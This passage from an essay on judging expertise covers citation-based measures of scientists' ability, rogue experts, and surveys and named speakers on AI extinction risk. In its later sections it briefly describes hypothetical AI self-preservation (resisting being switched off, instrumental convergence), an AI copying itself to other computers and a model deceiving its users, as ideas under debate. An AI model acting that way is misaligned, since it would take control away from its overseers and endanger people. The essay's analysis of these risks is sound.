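Evidence from physicists' careers suggests that a long record can stay informative for decades, at least for people who keep publishing. In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact* (*Science*, 2016), Sinatra, Wang and colleagues studied 2,887 physicists whose publications in the *Physical Review* journals spanned at least twenty years. Each had written at least ten papers, and at least one every five years. Each physicist's most-cited paper, measured by citations ten years after publication, was equally likely to be their first, their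 last, or any in between. The researchers call this the random-impact rule and found that it also held in six other disciplines.

Most of the physicists published their most-cited paper in the first twenty years of their careers, but only because they wrote more papers then. A late paper was as likely as an early one to become the most cited. The chemist John Fenn won a Nobel Prize in 2002 for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire.

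Sinatra and colleagues then modelled the number of citations a paper receives in ten years as

$$c_{10}=Q_i\,p,$$

where $p$ is the potential of the project, which varies by luck, and $Q_i$ is a factor that stays the same throughout scientist $i$'s career. On a logarithmic scale the two parts add up, and they estimated a variance of 0.21 for $Q$ and 0.93 for $p$. The personal factor therefore accounts for only about 18% of the variation between single papers (0.21 out of 1.14), which makes one famous paper weak evidence about its author. Luck tends to average out over a long career, however. If we compare scientists by their average over 20 papers, the variance due to luck falls to 0.93/20, and the personal factor accounts for about 82% of the differences.

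The factor also seems to be stable. Sinatra and colleagues compared its value in the first and second halves of the careers of 823 physicists with at least fifty papers each. For 95% of them, the difference was no larger than chance would produce.

The study supports the conclusion that the later papers of scientists who keep publishing do about as well as their earlier ones. It can't show that scientists rarely lose the ability to contribute, because its sample would not include a physicist who ran out of ideas and published nothing for ten years, as Ruth might have.

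#### What the stable factor measures

$Q$ measures citations, and its discoverers describe it differently from each other. In *Success can come at any age, according to study* (Singer, 2016), Albert-László Barabási says that it captures a combination of ability, education and knowledge. His co-author Roberta Sinatra says it is "not a measure of the quality of a scientist" but of how other scientists perceive that scientist's output, a perception that may also depend on institution, location or gender.

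*Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (Simkin, 2021) shows that a similar pattern can arise without differences in talent. Simkin simulated 1,000 equally talented scientists with 25 papers each. Later authors mostly copied references from earlier papers, and copied a reference more readily if its author already had many citations. In over half of the simulations, at least one scientist had written three or more of the 25 most-cited papers. If citations were purely random, the probability of this would be about 0.2%.

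Citations are still some evidence of ability. Simkin checked a list of the 100,000 most-cited scientists against the winners of the Abel Prize, one of the highest honours in mathematics. The list included 6 of the 22 winners (27%), compared with less than 1% of all mathematicians. Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, was not on it. So being on the list is a good sign of a mathematician's ability, but not being on it means little.

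#### Later tests

Jobs and incentives also affect when people do their best-known work. Tripodi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Tenure and Research Trajectories*, followed 12,611 American academics from five years before they received tenure, a permanent post, to five years after. Their most-cited papers tended to come before tenure. In comparison groups of researchers who were not on a tenure track, the timing was random, as Sinatra and colleagues had found. After tenure, publication rates stayed high in laboratory subjects such as chemistry but fell in others, including mathematics and sociology. Tenure presumably doesn't make mathematicians less able, so a decade of few publications after tenure is weaker evidence of reduced ability in a mathematician than in a chemist.

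Some researchers have looked at originality instead of citation counts, using a disruption index that is high if later papers cite a work without also citing the works in its bibliography. In *Quantifying the dynamics of peak innovation in scientific careers* (2023), Li, Livan and Righi found that computer scientists and physicists tend to publish their most disruptive paper earlier than chance would predict. In 2026 Cui and colleagues reported in *Science* that disruptive work becomes rarer as scientists' careers go on.

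This would suggest that old records overstate present ability if the index measured originality, but Larrègue and Gingras (2026) argue in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* that it doesn't. A paper cited by only three later papers can get a clearly positive score. In the data that Cui and colleagues used, the countries with the largest shares of disruptive papers were Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%), while China had 26.9%. Larrègue and Gingras suggest that scientists in some countries may simply be replacing international references with local ones. The index may likewise show only that younger scientists cite differently from older ones.

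Even a real decline might not reflect a loss of ability. James Evans, one of Cui's co-authors, says in the University of Chicago's *New research shows scientific innovation narrows as scientists age* that other people push well-known scholars back to the work that made them famous, the way fans ask an ageing musician for the old hits.

Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers*, tested the random-impact rule on programmers who publish free software packages. They measured success by how many other packages came to depend on a programmer's work. The timing of the biggest success was again close to a lottery, with a slight lean towards the early career. To find out why some programmers keep succeeding, they looked at the correlation $r(k)$ between the success of works $k$ places apart in a career, and fitted

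$$r(k)=A+B\rho^k.$$

$A$ is the part of the correlation that stays constant however far apart the works are. The other term shrinks as $k$ grows, as it would if one success brought attention that helped the next few projects. The constant part was only about a fifth of the total, and Ibrahim and Zaki warn against equating even that with skill, because it may include visibility and position. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) similarly reports that scientists have periods of unusual success, usually lasting about five years.

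A second success is weaker evidence of ability when the first made it easier to achieve. In the example of the chemists, two independent results would raise the chance of ability from 10% to 94%. But if the first result brings funding and good students, 70% of the able chemists with one result might go on to a second, along with 20% of the less able chemists with one result. Two results would then raise the chance only to about 82%.

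### When able researchers are bad sources

In the late 1980s Robert Malone, then a graduate student in California, mixed messenger RNA with droplets of fat and found that human cells would take up the RNA and make protein from it. This was an early step towards the mRNA vaccines against Covid-19. During the pandemic, Malone became a prominent critic of those vaccines. According to *Misplaced trust in expertise*, he repeatedly misreported data on their side effects to argue that they were dangerous and ineffective. Opponents of vaccination emphasized his credentials.

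*Misplaced trust in expertise* calls Malone a rogue expert, meaning someone who is competent in a field but systematically makes claims about some question in it without adequate reasons. The astronomer Giovanni Schiaparelli was wrong when he reported straight lines on Mars in 1877, but he doesn't count as a rogue expert. The lines were an optical illusion, and his report was reasonable given the telescopes of the time. Percival Lowell does count as one, because he used the same observations to argue confidently that Martians had dug irrigation canals.

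Malone's case may be partly explained by his speaking outside his field. His early work arguably shows only that he could get RNA into cells, and judging whether a vaccine does more harm than good takes skill with a different kind of data, drawn from millions of patients. But this doesn't explain every such case, since Stapel invented data within his own field.

A more general explanation is that mistakes do much less harm in research than in testimony. A chemist who has ten ideas, nine of them wrong, can still advance chemistry a great deal, because she tests her ideas and her colleagues catch the errors she misses. If she announced all ten on the radio as facts, nine of the ten things her listeners learned from her would be false. So a layperson could be certain that someone can advance a field and still not know whether to believe what they say.

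Worsnip suggests a compromise: treat people as experts if they have the public status of experts and there is no strong positive reason to think them unreliable. Under this rule, someone who had heard only about Malone's early research could reasonably have believed him about vaccines, but not someone who also knew that other scientists had repeatedly refuted his claims. This is sensible advice about whom to trust, but it would make a poor definition of expertise, because Malone's competence doesn't depend on what his listeners have heard.

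### Eminence in psychology

In *Psychology's Reform Movement Needs a Reconceptualization of Scientific Expertise*, Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2023) argue that psychologists confuse expertise with eminence. Psychologists usually say that expertise consists of knowledge and skill, but in practice they judge it by posts, prizes and publications in respected journals, because these are much easier to check.

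One problem is that eminence shields people from criticism, as it did Stapel, who had won many awards. Another comes from the belief that good experimenters have an unteachable "intuitive flair", as the psychologist Roy Baumeister called it. If other researchers repeat a famous experiment and don't find the effect, the original experimenter can always say that the others lacked flair.

Uygun Tunç and Tunç also criticise the h-index, the largest number *h* such that *h* of a researcher's papers have at least *h* citations each. They would prefer measures of whether a researcher's findings hold up when others repeat the work.

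Suppose the chemists in the example work in a field that publishes striking results without much checking, so that 30% of its less able members have a notable result instead of 5%. A notable result would then raise the chance of ability to only 18%, even for researchers who did nothing wrong. If we counted only results that other laboratories had reproduced, and 50% of the able researchers and 1% of the rest had one, the chance would be 85%.

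### Whether novices can read a record

A layperson can't easily tell which results other laboratories have reproduced, or how much reproduction matters in a particular field. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks this difficulty affects all the usual tests of expertise. Goldman proposed five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between rival experts: how well they argue, whether other experts agree with them, how qualified judges rate them, what interests and biases they have, and how often they have been right. Levy accepts that these are relevant and that people use them, but argues that in lasting public disputes, novices can't apply them deeply enough to find out who deserves trust.

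Agreement among scientists is strong evidence only if they are independent enough of one another. Yet scientists constantly have to rely on each other's work, and it takes detailed knowledge of a field to tell healthy reliance from groupthink. Dissenters can also say that high citation counts come from a closed circle citing itself. Credentials don't settle such disputes either, since opponents of mainstream climate science could point to Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences.

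Past successes can also be hard to interpret. If a mechanic replaces someone's brake pads and the car stops properly, that is evidence that he can fit brake pads, but it is not good evidence that the old ones needed replacing.

Levy compares novices who try to settle these matters to scientists who pronounce on fields outside their own. If an eminent physicist is unreliable about virology, a layperson is unlikely to do better at judging between virologists. He thinks the usual tests only let people extend their trust from sources they already accept to new ones, and that this happens on both sides of a dispute.

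The novice would struggle to calculate the 57% in the first example for this reason. She would have to know how often able and less able chemists get notable results, and which results are notable. She could ask a chemist, but then she would already be trusting one.

Levy's argument is most convincing for disputes like the one over climate change, in which well-funded people have worked to make both sides look equally expert. It is less convincing for a choice between two surgeons, where nobody has tried to disguise the evidence. Levy also concedes that judging between two answers may take less expertise than finding one.

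A novice could instead trust the scientists whom other scientists most respect, since scientists are better placed to read one another's records. Huang, in *Track Records*, uses a computer model to show how this can fail. The scientists in her model repeatedly toss the same biased coin, estimate how often it lands heads, and see how accurate one another's predictions have been. If they also adopt the opinions of those with the best records so far, some of whom may only have been lucky, the community tends to settle too early on the views of a few people. Its estimates are then less accurate on average than when everyone relies on their own tosses alone, and a scientist's standing is a worse guide to who is right. Real scientists, unlike those in the model, often publish their data as well as their conclusions, so their colleagues have a better chance of noticing when a respected scientist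 is wrong.

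## Judging people who speak about AI risk

A novice who can't tell which respected scientist to believe could instead look at what thousands of scientists think. Several groups have surveyed scientists about AI risk, the danger that advanced AI will cause human extinction or permanently take control of the future away from people. But anyone who surveys experts needs a working definition of expertise to decide whom to invite.

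### Choosing experts for a survey

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, chose people by their publications. In autumn 2023 they wrote to almost 20,000 researchers who had published in one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. About 15%, or 2,778 people, took part. Each received one of three randomly assigned questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

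| Probability of extinction or similar disempowerment | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| From future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| From human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| From future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high estimates. The answers are also slightly inconsistent. The median was higher for extinction from losing control of AI than for extinction from AI advances of any kind, even though the second category includes the first. Grace and colleagues randomly assigned people to the questions, so the difference probably comes from the wording.

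People still quote these figures. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Katja Grace published in October 2025, mentions a 2024 wave of the survey but says only that the results are coming soon. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models the same question and still used the 2023 answers as its human comparison.

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to treating AI authors as forecasters. They criticize the 2023 survey for assuming that its respondents had privileged access to the relevant knowledge. In summer 2024 they surveyed 4,260 AI preprint authors and asked what one thing worried them most about AI. Only about 3% of the answers named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation.

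The two surveys are consistent. Someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about false news, which is already a problem. In the 2023 survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern. The 3% for existential risk also depends on how the researchers sorted the answers. Karanam gives the full list in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, with separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%) and disempowerment (1.0%). Together, these four categories cover at most about 10% of the answers.

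*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who make regular forecasts for the Forecasting Research Institute. The Institute looked for people whom policymakers would be most inclined to consult. It invited highly cited computer scientists and economists, but also staff of AI companies and policy institutes, and people from *TIME* magazine's lists of the 100 most influential people in AI. Experts could recommend others, who qualified if they fitted one of the existing categories or had more than 1,000 citations (300 for early-career researchers).

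This is close to Worsnip's status conception, although much of the panelists' public standing comes from research. The panel also admits people who don't publish, and Murphy and colleagues could find citation counts for only 59% of its industry experts. The different kinds of expert made much the same forecasts. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement that has long worried about AI risk, made up 14% of those invited but 28% of the respondents, and correcting for this hardly changed the results. So the choice of experts seems to matter less than one might expect for most of the panel's questions.

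In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the risk of AI causing a catastrophe, defined as the death of more than 10% of the world's people within five years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert put the chance of this happening by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow until 2030, and 10% if it is rapid. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2023 ones, because humanity could survive such a catastrophe, or could lose control of its future without anyone dying.

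Experts and forecasters disagreed far more in an earlier project by the Forecasting Research Institute. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports on 22 people who held opposing views. The worried side, all of them experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptical side, mainly superforecasters (people with outstanding records of predicting world events), gave 0.12%. People with good records in research and people with good records in prediction can therefore disagree by a factor of more than 150. The gap doesn't show that experts in general are more worried than forecasters, because the Institute picked the participants for their disagreement.

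### What a publication rule picks out

The rule that Grace and colleagues used applies the record reading with a one-year time limit. Anyone can check it, and the people running the survey can't use it to favour those who agree with them.

However, people can contribute to a field without publishing in its six best-known venues. The rule leaves out a pioneer who stopped publishing two years ago, a roboticist who presents only at robotics conferences, and a company researcher whose employer keeps her results secret. It also leaves out people who test AI systems and write up the results as reports. As with the chemists who teach full time, a lack of papers is weak evidence against someone's expertise when their job doesn't reward publishing.

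People whose work has little to do with AI risk also count as experts under this rule. A student who helped with one paper on recognising traffic signs would qualify, even if they had never thought about extinction. Only about 10% of respondents said they had been particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

AI Impacts, which runs the survey, checked whether worried people had inflated the results by being keener to take part. Among respondents who had given the subject little or very little thought, the median was also 5%. This is good evidence against that bias, but it also makes the 5% harder to present as an expert judgement, because people who have barely considered a question are unlikely to be using any special competence in answering it. Grace and colleagues did find that people who had thought more about AI risk tended to give higher numbers, perhaps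 because thinking about the risk reveals reasons to worry, or because worried people think about it more.

A survey also misses experts who refuse to take it. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought many of the questions were written from the perspective of people who already believed in the danger.

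### Knowing AI and knowing the arguments about its risks

An AI researcher may know very little about research on AI risk. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested this in a survey of 111 people. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's probability of an AI catastrophe.) He emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, along with about 100 doctoral students and some personal contacts. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the fellowship programme that funded the survey.

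Field asked how well people knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same subgoals, such as keeping themselves running. He writes in his abstract that only 21% of the experts "had heard of" this term, but the rest of the paper shows that this is a mistake. The 21% are those who said they knew it well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. So at least 37% had heard of it, and probably a good many more.

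Even with this correction, most of the sample knew little or nothing about a central idea in the debate, while nearly everyone knew logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Field concludes that skill in developing AI doesn't automatically bring expertise in AI safety, and this seems right. Penzias and Wilson are a roughly parallel case, since they were experts in radio astronomy but not in cosmology.

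Field also suggests that sceptics may doubt the danger because they don't know the research, but the evidence for this is thin. People who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to think that others overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was only −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in that opinion. Field nevertheless calls the link between familiarity and concern strong. The safety researchers may explain much of the link, since they knew the terms and were by far the most worried. They made up 9% of the sample, about ten people at most, and had presumably chosen their jobs partly because they were worried.

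Knowing the vocabulary is also a poor test of understanding. Denny could memorise a definition of instrumental convergence in a minute. And 51% of the respondents agreed that advanced AIs will spontaneously develop drives towards self-preservation and control. That is much the same idea as instrumental convergence, so some of them accepted it without knowing the term.

### Retired pioneers

Journalists and politicians mostly consult named people rather than anonymous survey respondents. Each reading of the research-based definition can be applied to these people, but only relative to a particular field, and "AI risk" spans fields from computer science to politics. The verdicts below concern the field in which each person has worked. They don't settle whether that field covers what the person says about extinction.

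Geoffrey Hinton helped develop the neural networks on which current AI depends, and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. He left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the risks. In September 2026 he addressed a briefing for US senators. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) quotes his warning that an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people" even if nobody intends harm. This is instrumental convergence, the idea most of Field's respondents hardly knew. In November Hinton repeated his warnings to Kennedy for *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming* (2026).

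The record reading makes Hinton an expert on neural networks for life. His status is less certain under the ability reading. When he left Google at 75, he told *MIT Technology Review* that he was getting too old for technical work that required remembering lots of details. If he can still come up with good new ideas, he is like Vera, the geneticist who would rather garden. If he no longer can but still follows the field, he is like Ruth, and should still count as an expert.

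*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists Hinton's estimate of the risk as 50%, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists it as 10–20%. Both figures come from Hinton's own statements. His own impression is that the danger is above 50%, but he lowers the number because other people he respects are less worried. Anyone who averages his lower figure with theirs therefore counts their views twice.

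Rodney Brooks is a sceptic with a comparable career. He directed MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory, retired from the university in 2010, and kept building robots at companies he had co-founded. In 2014 he wrote that AI is a tool, not a threat, and that it was a mistake to worry about malevolent AI emerging in the next few hundred years. Under the record reading, he is an expert in robotics, and his later work in industry suggests that he is also one under the other readings.

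Since 2018 Brooks has also published dated predictions about self-driving cars, robots and AI, and has graded them himself every year. Novices can check this record, though they have to watch how strictly he grades. His experience is good evidence about how long machines take to learn to work in kitchens and warehouses, but weaker evidence about AI systems that act through computers, since they could do damage without a body.

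### Active researchers

Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, with Hinton. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes Bengio as the most cited living scientist and quotes his 2023 estimate of a 20% chance that AI turns out catastrophic. LeCun put the chance below 1% that year. Both have continued to do research. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer kinds of AI, in 2025. LeCun left Meta soon afterwards to start a company that builds AI systems meant to understand the physical world.

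Bengio and LeCun are experts in machine learning on all three readings and on every rival definition, so a definition of expertise can't help a novice decide which of them to believe.

LeCun also doesn't fit Field's suggestion that scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. In 2019 he debated instrumental convergence at length online with Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. LeCun argued that people want to dominate one another because of how they evolved, and that an intelligent machine would have no such drive unless somebody built it in. Russell replied that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal while off. A novice can partly follow this exchange, and learns more from it than from comparing the two sides' prizes.

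### Evaluators and report writers

METR is a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do. Its best-known measure, the time horizon, is the length of task a system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR publishes many of its results as reports on its own website, so a rule that judged expertise by conference papers would miss some of its staff.

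Even so, METR's researchers have contributed to the field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a survey that asked panelists, including highly cited professors, to predict METR's future measurements. The professors were forecasting the results of people who might not have been invited to the panel under a publication rule. The record reading should count useful reports, because Croce asks for contributions to knowledge and not for articles. If it does, it includes METR's leading researchers.

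People who expect rapid AI progress quote METR's time horizons, while sceptics have quoted its 2025 finding that AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower on their own projects. A listener's preference for one finding over the other doesn't affect whether METR's staff are experts.

On the situated reading, an evaluator's expertise depends partly on AI companies. If a company stopped sharing its unreleased models, METR could no longer study them, and METR's staff would immediately lose some of their expertise without forgetting anything. This conclusion is as hard to accept as the same conclusion about Shyler, the chemist whose university closed her laboratory.

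David Robinson, who resigned from OpenAI in 2026 and criticised its culture, had led the writing of its safety reports. These reports describe the tests that the company ran on a new model and the dangers it found. They mostly apply known tests to a new case, so writing them well takes judgement but need not advance any field. OpenAI publishes the reports under its own name, and outsiders can't easily tell which judgements were Robinson's. That makes his record hard to assess, and a novice would do better to ask other people who worked on the reports.

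His criticism of OpenAI's culture is a different kind of claim, because he makes it as a witness, like anyone else who worked there. Its credibility depends on whether he is honest and saw what he describes, and his research ability has little to do with either.

### Independent writers

Eliezer Yudkowsky has no degree and has spent more than twenty years writing about the dangers of advanced AI, mostly outside academic journals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* gives his probability of catastrophe as above 95%. Researchers have taken up several of his ideas, including "coherent extrapolated volition", the proposal that an AI should aim at what humanity would want if we were wiser and better informed. Field took this term from reviews of the AI safety literature and used it as his hardest test of familiarity with the subject. Only 8% of his sample knew it well or fairly well.

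On the record reading, whether this makes Yudkowsky an expert depends on what counts as progress. On Ross's account, a community makes partial progress when it takes up an important question, and Yudkowsky helped get researchers to ask how to give an AI good goals. But raising an excellent question about the brain didn't make Gall competent to judge people's traits from their skulls. Croce's definition requires true answers to disputed questions, and nobody has settled whether Yudkowsky's main answers are true. A novice using it would have to decide whether Yudkowsky is right before deciding whether he is an expert.

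The ability reading has the same problem. Yudkowsky has produced ideas that other people used over many years, so his influence wasn't a fluke like Ravidat's discovery of Lascaux. But Clive, the crank with the perpetual-motion machines, also reliably gave physicists something to work on. Unlike Clive's work, Yudkowsky's shows competence that serious researchers recognise, even when they reject his conclusions. That is a reason to call him competent in the theory of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people want, but it gives little reason to accept the figure of 95%.

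The pseudonymous writer titotal, who has criticised several arguments for AI catastrophe, is a sceptical counterpart. In 2025 readers noticed a mistake in how the Forecasting Research Institute had reported its panel's answers to one question. The question asked panelists to predict how the panel would later describe the pace of AI progress, not how likely each pace was. Titotal described the problem in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* and discussed it with the Institute. According to the comments on the Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the Institute then revised its report.

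This correctly answered a disputed question and made other people's beliefs about the survey more accurate. But it required careful reasoning about survey questions, and like Hardy's algebra in genetics, that skill doesn't show wide competence in the field that benefited. Titotal may well have such competence, but the evidence would have to come from other work.

### The readings compared

The table gives the verdicts for each person's own field. The second column shows whether a rule like the one in the 2023 survey, which requires a recent paper in a leading AI venue, would probably include them. Reports count as contributions, and Hinton and Brooks are assumed to have kept up with their fields.

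| Speaker and field | Publication rule | Record reading | Ability reading | Situated reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton (alarmed): neural networks | Not once he stops publishing | Expert | Probably an expert | Probably an expert |
| Brooks (sceptical): robotics | Probably excluded | Expert | Expert | Expert |
| Bengio (alarmed): machine learning | Included | Expert | Expert | Expert |
| LeCun (sceptical): machine learning | Included | Expert | Expert | Expert |
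| METR's leading researchers (mixed): testing AI systems | Some included | Expert | Expert | Expert, while they have access to the systems |
| Robinson (critical of OpenAI): assessing new models | Probably excluded | Unclear | Unclear | Doubtful since he left |
| Yudkowsky (alarmed): alignment theory | Probably excluded | Depends on what counts as progress | Depends on whether his methods are sound | Same as the ability reading |
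| Titotal (sceptical): criticism of forecasts | Probably excluded | One modest contribution | Probably, if modest contributions are enough | Same as the ability reading |

Neither alarmed nor sceptical speakers do better overall. The three readings differ most over people who depend on a company's models, and the publication rule differs from all three over people who write reports or essays. The readings mostly agree about the most famous people, but a listener needs a definition least for them.

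### What to ask about a speaker

It is more useful for a listener to ask whether the speaker's knowledge is current, whether their competence covers the claim, and whether their work shows that competence.

Current knowledge matters a great deal in AI because the field moves even faster than Helen's genetics. Someone who last studied language models closely in 2023 may be badly wrong about what they can do in late 2026. A listener can test whether a speaker is up to date by asking what they think of a particular recent result. A pioneer who answers only with general principles may be right about them, but his fame is little evidence that he understands the latest systems.

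The scope of a claim is easier to misjudge, since one speech may contain several kinds of claim. When LeCun says that a certain kind of system can't plan well, his work is directly relevant. When he says that the chance of extinction is below 1%, he is also predicting what companies, armies and governments will do, and his work on neural networks covers very little of that. The same is true of Bengio's 20% estimate. An evaluator may be the best source on whether a model can write working malware but have no special knowledge of whether a law against it would help. The epidemiologists Fileva discusses were in this position when governments asked them about lockdowns.

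Looking at a speaker's work is the hardest of these checks for a novice, but some kinds of work are easier to check than others. METR publishes its methods, and other researchers can compare its measurements with their own. Brooks puts dates on his predictions. A single number for the probability of doom has neither a published method nor a date. A listener learns more by asking which steps led to the number and which of those steps other competent people reject.

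Financial and personal interests also matter, but they are rarely confined to one side. LeCun has an AI company, Bengio leads an organisation whose purpose depends on AI being dangerous, and Yudkowsky has co-written a book that predicts extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues advise scepticism towards anyone who assesses a technology in which they have a political or financial stake. Listeners who applied this advice strictly would rule out almost everyone they could consult.

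### Whether anyone is an expert on AI risk

One could object that nobody is an expert on whether AI will cause human extinction. Doctors learn from how their patients fare, but nobody has observed what happens to civilisations that develop advanced AI. AI Impacts discusses a version of this objection, that even AI experts have no valid technical basis for predicting the future of AI.

The survey results give the objection some support. Grace and colleagues asked some people when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same question about every occupation. These seem to be nearly the same event, but the combined forecasts were an even chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. If the respondents had a firm grasp of the subject, rewording the question should not have moved their forecasts by 69 years.

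Researchers have also underestimated the speed of AI progress in some of their forecasts. Respondents in 2023 expected AI to need about 27 years to have an even chance of solving long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. The proof of one of these, the Riemann hypothesis, that Mowshowitz describes was produced by Alpöge and Claude only three years later, in November 2026. In spring 2026, the median expert on the Institute's panel predicted that an AI would complete 3.4-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model that had already reached 3.1 hours. These errors matter for AI risk because the same panel thinks catastrophe is five times as likely if progress is rapid.

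A few bad forecasts don't show that the forecasters know nothing, since something given an even chance of happening by 2050 could still happen early. And "Will AI cause extinction?" combines several questions that some people are clearly better able to answer than others. Someone who trains language models knows more than most people about whether training reliably gives the models the goals their makers intended. A cybersecurity specialist knows more about whether a model could copy itself to other computers, and a political scientist knows more about whether governments would react in time. None of them can answer the whole question alone, but each can correct mistakes that the others would make.

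Grundmann requires an expert to be sufficiently competent, and perhaps nobody is competent enough to estimate the probability of extinction, however much better some people are than others. Croce defines expertise as the capacity to advance a field, which a person can have even when almost everything in the field is unsettled. She might, for instance, be able to devise a better test for whether a model is deceiving its users. Croce's definition therefore has a real advantage, because people can count as experts in a young field before anyone knows the answers that laypeople most want. But a person's ability to make progress is not evidence that her present guess about extinction is accurate.

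AI Impacts gives two reasons for listening to AI researchers even if their forecasts are unreliable. First, the surveys show that some people who work in AI worry about extinction, which many people used to deny. Second, governments have to act on some guess about the future, and a well-informed guess is better than one that nobody has examined. The first reason doesn't depend on expertise in forecasting, since researchers are the best authorities on whether they are worried. The second requires only that researchers guess somewhat better than whoever would otherwise do the guessing. That is likely for questions about what AI systems will be able to do, but much less certain for questions about how the rest of the world will respond.
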